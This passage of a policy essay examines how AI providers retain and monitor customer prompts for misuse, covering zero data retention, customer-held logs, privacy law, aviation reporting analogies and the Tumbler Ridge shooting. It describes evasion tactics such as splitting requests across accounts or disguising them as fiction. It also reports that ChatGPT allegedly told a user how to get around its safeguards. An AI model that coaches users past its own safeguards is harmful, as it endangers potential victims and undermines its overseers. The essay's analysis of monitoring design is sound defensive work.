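A stricter Advanced AI Safety Addendum applies to models such as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Google logs all traffic to these models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It warns that customers may not be able to opt out and does not repeat the master-agreement exemption. Google lets cloud customers encrypt much of their data with keys they manage, but those keys do not cover either kind of abuse log. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a customer must also let Google share the text, which could include a psychiatric note, with Anthropic.

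A single employee with the right permission can accept the addendum on the organisation's behalf, once for each project. The standard administrator role includes that permission, and Google advises customers to restrict who has it. If a hospital doesn't, a developer could accept 30 days of logging without consulting the privacy officer.

### Why checking one request at a time misses misuse

Providers could avoid storing text by checking each request as it arrives and then discarding it. But they would then miss cyberattacks in which each request looks like ordinary research, a kind The Next Web describes in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

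Some arithmetic shows how much forgetting costs. Suppose that one security customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as defenders to send a certain kind of request. A single request of this kind raises the chance that the customer is an attacker to about 1 in 5,000, and no sensible provider would suspend an account on that basis. If the customer's first ten requests are all of this kind, the chance is about 9%. After 15 it is about 77%. A system that forgets each request never gets past 1 in 5,000. (Real evidence would build up more slowly, because requests within one honest project also resemble one another.)

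An attacker who sends the 15 requests from 15 accounts defeats monitoring that keeps a separate record for each account. The provider then has to link the accounts, perhaps by payment details, timing or similar wording. Stolen credentials cause a related problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved credentials taken from business customers, which is hard to detect without knowing what the customer's normal traffic looks like.

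Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. That information need not be text. In the example, one running total per customer would be enough, and providers could compute it from the classifier results they keep anyway.

Saved scores have a different limit because they cover only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. If investigators discovered in October that attackers had been disguising their requests as questions about a game, they would need September's text to find the earlier cases. The argument for keeping text is therefore strongest for finding new kinds of misuse and checking doubtful flags, and weak for patterns the provider can already count.

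### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies to models whose capabilities create more risk if misused, and the company deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The rule also applies when the model runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A workspace with access to a covered model cannot have zero data retention, even for requests to other models. A hospital that wanted to try Fable 5 on its rota while keeping zero data retention for its psychiatric notes would have had to use separate workspaces.

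On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an alternative for businesses that objected to Anthropic's rule. The system keeps the text from OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI now requires it for GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with Anthropic's rule.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, describes the system based on OpenAI's technical guide. When a classifier refers an interaction for review or a sampling policy selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each item is stored, but no copy. If the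 automated review finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets its category and severity. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide on enforcement, and a customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the prompt and response.

The word "zero" is a little misleading, since someone stores text for 30 days. Convective tells customers that their own retention policies must account for these records.

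On 1 September Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes months of work with eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The banks wanted to know whether and when a person would be allowed to see their data.

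Banks asked for this because rules restrict who may see some of their information, such as legally privileged documents, and their own reviewers already have clearance. The hospital's clinicians may likewise lawfully read a psychiatric note, and they would judge a flag on "suicidal thoughts denied" better than a provider's reviewer would.

OpenAI's system reached customers first. OpenAI began rolling it out in phases on 22 September, and by late November its documentation listed the system as an available option and cited a technical white paper on it. Anthropic's documentation at that time still described Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as due to roll out in phases from the autumn.

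Until it does, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. A hospital that runs its own transcription tool might qualify, but a company that sells such a tool to hospitals would need separate terms. Anthropic still runs classifiers on these customers' traffic as it passes and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But the June rule was based on the claim that such checks are not enough, so for months Anthropic has accepted the gap that the rule was supposed to close for these customers. It may think that vetted companies using a model internally pose little risk, which is reasonable but weakens the claim that storing text for 30 days is essential for everyone.

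Neither company has extended these designs to the general public. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Private Safety Processing does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, which have never had zero data retention.

### Who holds the text, the keys and the flags

OpenAI has two further arrangements for customers who would normally have zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. After notifying a customer in writing, it can impose either one by making particular models ineligible for the customer's usual arrangement. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure and keeps employees from reading it unless the law requires a review. Under Safety Retention, which is for cases where OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may store the text its classifiers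 flag and have employees read it.

The table shows Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all its optional parts turned on.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text? | Who holds the keys? | Who runs detection? | Who sees a flag? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | nobody, except for suspected child abuse images | no text to encrypt | OpenAI, one interaction at a time | OpenAI, without the text | OpenAI |
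| OpenAI, the same with Private Safety Processing | the customer, 30 days, flagged and sampled text | OpenAI's key is not enough if the customer adds its own | OpenAI's software | the customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | both |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI | not stated | OpenAI's software | OpenAI, normally without the text | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text | not stated | OpenAI | OpenAI's employees, with the text | OpenAI |
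| Anthropic, covered models by default | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic, unless the customer opts to manage them | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | the customer | the customer | Anthropic's software | the customer; not stated for Anthropic | the customer; not stated for Anthropic |
| Google, most models | Google, up to 90 days, prompts under suspicion | not the customer | Google | Google's employees | Google |
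| Google, Advanced AI | Google, up to 30 days, all text | not the customer | Google | Google's employees | Google |

In August, OpenAI said that when it stored the text itself, the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's employees would have no copy of them. It describes Private Retention's logs only as encrypted, and allows for human review when the law requires it. Someone must be able to decrypt the text for that review, so a hospital should ask who can.

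The two newest designs also differ in how much text they save. Anthropic's software searches a window of traffic, which seems to mean all of it. OpenAI's system saves only what a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects. If someone splits a dangerous procedure into innocent-looking requests, the classifier might refer none of them, and a random sample will seldom contain all the parts. OpenAI's policy might work better than random sampling, for example by saving everything from an account after its first referral. Whoever holds the keys, a smaller record protects confidentiality better but makes it harder to find misuse that no single request reveals.

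Gogia compares the companies' approaches to a police case, in which Anthropic wants enough text to investigate, whereas OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case file and the provider to hold the alert. He said this a week before Anthropic announced its new design, which moves the case file to the customer too. In his view, zero data retention has shifted the work of investigating to the customer.

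### When the deployer is the wrongdoer

Giving the record to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a criminal steals a bank employee's password, or the employee misuses the model, the bank's security team wants to know and can stop it. The FDA's Sentinel system also leaves records with insurers, which have little reason to hide a side effect of another company's drug.

Letting customers hold their own monitoring records works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic caught one business running more than 100 fake social media personas for political clients. If that business had held its own monitoring record, the flags would have gone to the people who ran the personas. Anthropic decides who is eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and might never accept such a business, but vetting happens at the start, and a company can later change its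 conduct, owners or clients.

What happens after a flag is raised depends on whether the provider also sees it. OpenAI does under Private Safety Processing, so the customer cannot suppress the flag. Anthropic writes that the customer's people "take it from there" and that no review by Anthropic employees is required. It does not say whether it also receives the flag, or what it does if a customer ignores one. Anthropic could close this gap, the largest in the published description, without reading any text by keeping each flag's category and severity, as OpenAI does.

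A category and a severity are not enough to show whether a customer has done anything wrong, though. Suppose OpenAI receives a severe alert about a customer, and the customer replies that its staff were testing their own systems. OpenAI cannot read the text to check, so it must either suspend the customer on the basis of an automated alert or accept an explanation that may be false. If one alert in 24 were right, as in the earlier example of flags that a second classifier had checked, suspending every flagged customer would punish 23 innocent ones for each guilty one. Alerts based on weeks of related activity should be more accurate, but neither company has published an error rate. The customer also decides which text to share in an appeal, so a guilty one will share only the harmless part.

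OpenAI addresses this with Safety Retention, which lets it start storing flagged text and have employees read it once it suspects a customer. The weakness is that OpenAI gives the customer written notice in advance. This is fair to an honest customer, which may need to stop sending patients' notes before anyone reads them, but it also gives a dishonest one time to stop or move to another provider. Storage also begins only when Safety Retention is turned on, so any record of what the customer did earlier is in the customer's own storage, if one exists at all.

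A customer that controls its storage can usually delete the records in it. OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing, but not what it contained. A provider could also keep a cryptographic hash of each record, a short string computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if the customer later hands over a record, the provider can check that it is the original. The provider could then treat missing or altered records as a breach of contract, whatever they contained. This would protect the evidence without letting the provider read it in advance, but it wouldn't force the customer to hand anything over.

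Deployers that ignore their flags are probably much more common than criminal ones. A small company may turn on customer-held storage because its lawyers prefer it and never assign anyone to read the alerts. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI can at least see that the account has the same severe alert week after week. If only the customer receives the flags, outsiders can't distinguish a company that ignores them from one that has none.

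Letting the customer hold the text is a good answer to the confidentiality objection only if the provider keeps some record of the flags. A hospital loses very little confidentiality if OpenAI or Anthropic knows that its account produced 40 self-harm alerts on Tuesday.

### Making the promise checkable

So far, the hospital has to trust the provider's claim that employees cannot read the text. Some companies are trying to use hardware to remove the need for that trust. Providers usually encrypt text on disk and on the network, but the text is unencrypted in memory while the model processes it. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere has adopted confidential computing, which also protects the text during processing, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see it. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model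 so that outside auditors can confirm that it does not log or export anything.

That proof would reassure the hospital, but a system that saves nothing also leaves no record of harm. The deployer would have to create its own record, as it would if it ran the model on its own machines.

The same hardware could also support monitoring. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes combining confidential computing with remote attestation, in which a computer gives cryptographic proof of the software it is running. Before sending any text, a customer could then check that it will reach only an approved classifier and that only a category and severity will come out. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider needs to change its classifiers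 quickly when attackers find a way around them, and the customer has to check the software again after each change.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that such systems do not give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, among others, and the abuse monitoring system itself. A classifier that reports "self-harm, severe" about a named account reveals private information about the user, however well the hardware protects the sentence that triggered the report.

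### What courts can do with a stored log

A court can require a provider to keep logs that it planned to delete after 30 days. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. She issued the order in The New York Times's copyright case against the company, in which publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for their articles. The order covered developers' traffic as well as ordinary chats, including conversations that users had deleted. It did not affect developers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

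OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. By then, a log meant to hold at most 30 days of a developer's text could have held more than 130 days of it. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

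The users had no part in the dispute over newspaper articles, and most presumably never knew that a court was deciding what would happen to their conversations. Removing names and addresses helps, but the content of a conversation can still identify someone, such as a person who asks about a rare disease and mentions being the only vet in a small town.

These orders are good evidence that a stored record creates a risk unrelated to its purpose, but weaker evidence against monitoring itself. Judges had reason to want the text of ChatGPT's answers because the dispute was about what the answers copied. A table of daily flag counts would not have helped the publishers, and disclosing it would have harmed nobody.

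Moving the text to the customer changes who receives the court order. If a patient sues the hospital over a mistake in her treatment, her lawyers can ask for the hospital's monitoring records. This might be a reason to keep them, because if the tool dropped the word "denied" from her note, a stored copy of the dictation could be the only proof of the error.

### Limits on purpose and duration

European privacy law allows a company to monitor for misuse but restricts what else it may do with the record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to reuse the data in ways that conflict with those purposes. A provider that kept prompts to look for misuse could not simply decide later to train a model on them. Google and OpenAI rule out training on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. The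 regulation treats scientific and statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if the company takes suitable precautions. A study that compared flag rates with filtering on and off could qualify.

The GDPR doesn't set a retention period in days, but it requires a company to collect no more data than its purpose needs and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A provider therefore has to be able to explain why it needs 30 days and not seven. Anthropic's reason, that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, justifies keeping some data for a time, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right length. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how much more misuse a longer window catches. A provider could easily produce them by counting how many of the cases it caught with a 30-day window it would have missed with a 7-day one.

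Under the regulation, the hospital normally decides why and how to use its patients' data, and the provider follows the hospital's instructions. If the provider searches the text for its own purposes, it may take on the legal duties of a company that makes those decisions, including having its own lawful reason. Health data also need an additional justification, and the regulation does not list a general interest in preventing abuse as one. A provider will therefore find it much harder to defend storing psychiatric notes for 30 days than storing computer code for the same period.

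In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's phone and internet communications, but not the contents, for between six months and two years so that the police could use them. The court objected that the law covered people with no link to any crime and did not tie the length of storage to how useful the data were. The ruling concerned a legal duty to keep records, so it does not directly govern monitoring that a company chooses to do. But a future law that required AI providers to log every conversation could face the same objection, and would be harder to defend because it would cover the contents too.

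American law leaves more to contracts. Under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, a hospital may share patients' information with a contractor that signs an agreement to protect it. HIPAA generally limits use and disclosure to the minimum necessary for the purpose, with an exception for treatment, and sets no maximum period for keeping records. OpenAI therefore lets hospitals that have signed its healthcare agreement process patients' information even under Private Retention and Safety Retention. Under Safety Retention, an OpenAI employee could read a flagged psychiatric note without putting the hospital in breach of its agreement with OpenAI, though the hospital might still have broken a promise to the patient.

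## What follows once harm has been seen

An employee who reads a flagged conversation must decide whether to act on it. Turning off blocking lets the text through while the classifier keeps scoring it, but this usually doesn't separate monitoring from punishment. The people who study flags may still be able to suspend accounts, and a regulator or court may still be able to use a record of harm against whoever supplied it.

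If content filtering and safety monitoring have separate switches but nothing else changes, a hospital could still lose its account over its self-harm flags or have to give its log to a patient's lawyers. The argument for also protecting deployers from these consequences is that people who expect punishment keep quiet, as many of the doctors and nurses did in the studies of drug reactions.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

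On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such mistakes. But pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

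A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a written account with their name and phone number. An analyst may call with questions. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it. It removes other identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

By regulation, the FAA "will not use reports submitted to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration" in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. The FAA can still learn of a pilot's mistake from radar and record a violation. It will then waive the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and meets other conditions, such as that the mistake was inadvertent and that the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

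NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Protection from punishment explains only part of that growth. People also flew more, online forms made filing easier, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes.

Reporting changed more suddenly in Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory and penalised staff who failed to report, so we cannot attribute all of the increase to the protection.

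### Keeping safety reports out of court

Hospitals fear patients' lawyers more than regulators, and US device law limits what those lawyers can use. A hospital's report to the FDA is not "admissible into evidence or otherwise used in any civil action involving private parties" unless whoever made it knew it was false. The rule also protects hospital staff and doctors who report voluntarily, but not manufacturers. FDA regulations let a manufacturer deny that its report admits fault, which is much weaker protection.

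The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's analysis of its own errors if the hospital prepares it for a registered patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from many hospitals. People suing the hospital generally cannot obtain the analysis or use it in court, though they can still get the patient's medical record. A hospital therefore cannot hide what happened to a patient by sending the chart to a safety organisation, but its staff can generally discuss why it happened without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

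There is little evidence that these laws increased reporting. A federal inspector found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors they reported. Device reports have been protected since 1990, yet the FDA's 2015 inspections still found hospitals failing to report on time. Fear of lawsuits is only one reason for not reporting.

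Legal protection would not make a classifier flag more, but it could matter to the deployer, who has reason to fear punishment and often decides whether to save the classifier's scores at all. Airline flight data is a closer parallel to this than NASA's reports. Many airlines routinely download it from their aircraft to look for unsafe flying, such as landing approaches that are too fast. Since 2001 the FAA has promised not to use data from an approved programme against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must have procedures for fixing the problems it finds and must tell the FAA about the fixes.

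An AI provider could offer deployers the same bargain. A deployer that turned off blocking would save the scores, have someone review them, and correct the problems they revealed. In return, the provider would not suspend the deployer because of those scores unless the misuse was deliberate. No provider appears to offer such terms. The duty to correct problems is essential, because without it a deployer could collect evidence of harm indefinitely and still be protected from suspension.

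### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The opposite argument is that a record protects nobody unless someone acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

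On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

Some people inside OpenAI may have disagreed with the decision not to contact the police earlier. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has tested that claim, but even OpenAI's own version of events shows that detection worked and that any failure came afterwards. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

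After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, despite having a system to catch banned users who return. The ban had ended OpenAI's monitoring of the one account it knew to be worrying.

ChatGPT is OpenAI's own consumer product, so no deployer had turned off a filter. The case is evidence about what happens after a flag, and a flag from an unfiltered deployment would require the same decision.

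OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. O'Leary explains that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also says the revision began some months before the letter, so the shooting did not prompt all of it. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March the minister asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to Canada's national police.

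By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia. McIntyre reports that one plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. The plaintiff argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech.

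Access to the record is now in dispute. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released five days later, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted all of them kept secret. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

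### The temptation not to look

These lawsuits depend heavily on what OpenAI knew. Survivors allege that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). If OpenAI had never scanned its users' conversations, it would have had no flag to ignore, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should scan less.

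Early internet companies faced the same temptation not to review content. In 1991 a US court decided that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the content. Four years later a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which could be held liable for what users posted, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. In 1996 Congress removed this penalty for moderating by protecting online services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

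US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to search for it. This still gives them some incentive not to look, though many companies search anyway.

Choosing not to monitor also protects a company less than a cautious lawyer might hope. According to The Canadian Press, Corley said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Plaintiffs can claim that the product gave dangerous answers without proving that anyone at the company saw a flag. A company without monitoring would also struggle to show that its product's answers were safe.

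### Whether to make companies call the police

Legislators could remove the company's discretion by requiring it to report threats. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, sets out the main disagreement over such a duty. Supporters think it too risky to leave the decision to a profit-seeking company. Opponents expect companies to report anything ambiguous to avoid being sued, which would reduce users' privacy.

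US financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, which shows how many reports a duty to report can produce. Police could not read millions of AI conversations. Soon after the shooting, Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told the local news site paNOW that police lack the capacity to receive every suspicion, and that a broad duty would also cover behaviour that is not a problem.

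Canada's government has so far chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a duty to notify the police. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced in June, would make operators of certain chatbots publish the criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to do so, and report how many notifications they made. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's analysis, supports this choice because compulsory reporting to the police would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. A review after five years would consider whether to impose a duty to notify.

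The words "if any" are a weakness, because a company could comply by disclosing that it has no criteria. The B.C. government wants a national threshold instead, which would at least stop each company from choosing its own. Someone would still have to write one that a reviewer could apply to an ambiguous conversation. As of 5 December, the bill was before a parliamentary committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

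### Duties that continue when the filter is off

Bill C-34 would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill includes a section headed "Proactive search of content not required", but a deployer could not meet this duty with all detection turned off, because such a statement has to be detected before the chatbot can interrupt.

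The duty covers only publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. A companion app would therefore need to keep its self-harm detection on, but the law would not cover the hospital's internal transcription tool.

The EU's AI Act is wider in some respects and narrower in others. Its logging and monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. It includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an independent safety assessment. Five articles divide the work:

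- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks.
- **Article 19** makes the provider keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** makes the deployer monitor the system and keep its own logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
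- **Article 72** makes the provider actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.
- **Article 73** makes the provider report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the national authority. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, falling to ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

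EU legislators have postponed these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to begin. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

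In the Act, "provider" means whoever puts the high-risk system on the market. If a company builds a recruitment tool on Gemini, that company is normally the provider, Google supplies a component, and the employer using the tool is the deployer. Google must separately report serious incidents involving its most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office.

The American laws bind only the companies that develop the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report much the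 same incidents.

These laws concern disasters. One type of incident under SB 53 is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model must also play one of a few specified roles in the event, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge attack would not have met that definition. The other types of incident include a stolen model that causes injury and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls.

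| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Does turning the filter off end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging and monitoring | providers and deployers of high-risk systems | putting the system on the market or using it | no |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | providers, with deployers telling them first | a serious incident linked to the system | no |
| SB 53 | developers of the largest models | discovery of a critical safety incident | no |
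| RAISE Act | large developers of such models | a safety incident | no |
| Bill C-34, if passed | operators of regulated chatbots | a user expresses suicidal or violent intent | no, and the operator needs some detection to comply |

Filter status can still matter indirectly. SB 53's time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that monitors nothing may never have to report. Article 72 partly closes that gap for high-risk systems in the EU by requiring providers to monitor them.

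Turning a filter off could also give the deployer the provider's EU duties. Under EU law, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. Disabling a safeguard that the original provider relied on to show compliance might qualify, but using a setting that the provider planned for and assessed probably would not.

### From a flag to a suspension

Suppose a novel-writing app has turned off blocking for violence but still scores every conversation, and the provider keeps the text for 30 days. (The app and its numbers are invented.) In one month the classifier flags 1,000 conversations, and one is from a user who is planning a school shooting and describes it as a story. This disguise is realistic, since The Canadian Press cites a magazine's report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional.

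A language model first checks the flagged conversations for real people, places and dates, and keeps 20. If the planner's conversation is among them, the average chance that any one of the 20 is real rises from 0.1% to 5%. A person then reads the 20 and dismisses all but four, which raises the average to 25%. In one of the four, the user has asked when the doors open at a named school in his town and how to clear a jammed rifle.

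The provider should contact the police if the expected good outweighs the expected harm. If p is the chance that the threat is real, B the good done by reporting a real one and C the harm done by reporting an innocent person, that happens when

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that preventing the attack would do 1,000 times as much good as a mistaken police visit does harm, but that the police would prevent only one in ten of the attacks they hear about. B is then 100 times C, and the threshold is about 1%. All 20 conversations exceed it before anyone reads them, so the provider could justify sending 19 innocent writers' work to the police. Reading the conversations first takes perhaps ten hours and reduces the number of innocent writers reported to three. A provider that waited until a threat was more likely than not to be real would report none of the four remaining conversations and miss the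 planner.

The result depends on how rare real planners are. If only one flag in 100,000 came from a planner, the same two checks would leave 400 conversations for each real threat, so each conversation would have a 0.25% chance of being real. That is below the threshold, so the reviewer would need stronger evidence before calling the police. Sending all 400 would also leave the police less time for each, which would lower B and raise the threshold.

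The other steps need thresholds of their own, based on different evidence:

| Step | Who decides | What the threshold should depend on | What happens here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | the classifier | how violent the text is | the classifier flags 1,000 conversations |
| Human review | the provider's software | signs that the story concerns real people or places | a reviewer reads 20 |
| Report to the police | a senior reviewer with expert advice | the chance and severity of harm to someone | the provider reports four users |
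| Notice to the app | the reviewer | whether the app can identify or help the user | the provider gives notice within the hour |
| Suspension of the user | the provider or the app | a confirmed breach of the rules, after asking the police about timing | suspension for the planner, if the reviewer confirms a breach |
| Suspension of the app | a separate enforcement team | the app's own conduct | no suspension |

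The provider should notify the company that runs the app as well as the police, because the provider may know the user only as an account number, while the company has his email address and payment details. If only the company reviewed flags, its staff would have to decide whether to contact the police, and a small company may never have considered how to make that decision.

Suspending the user first could make matters worse, because he would learn that someone had noticed him and might open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. If the police want the account left open, the provider can still block answers about the school and the rifle.

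The app's filter setting should affect only how the provider interprets the first row. A thousand flags for violence would be alarming from a homework app but are routine from a thriller-writing app, so the number alone is no reason to suspend the thriller app. Once a reviewer has found a real school and a working rifle, the filter setting should not affect the provider's response.

The provider should suspend the whole app only for something the app has done, such as ignoring repeated notices or advertising itself to people who want help with attacks. If the app's own staff spot a user planning an attack and tell the provider, the provider should not count that report against the app, for the same reason that the FAA does not use safety reports sent to NASA to penalize the people who filed them.
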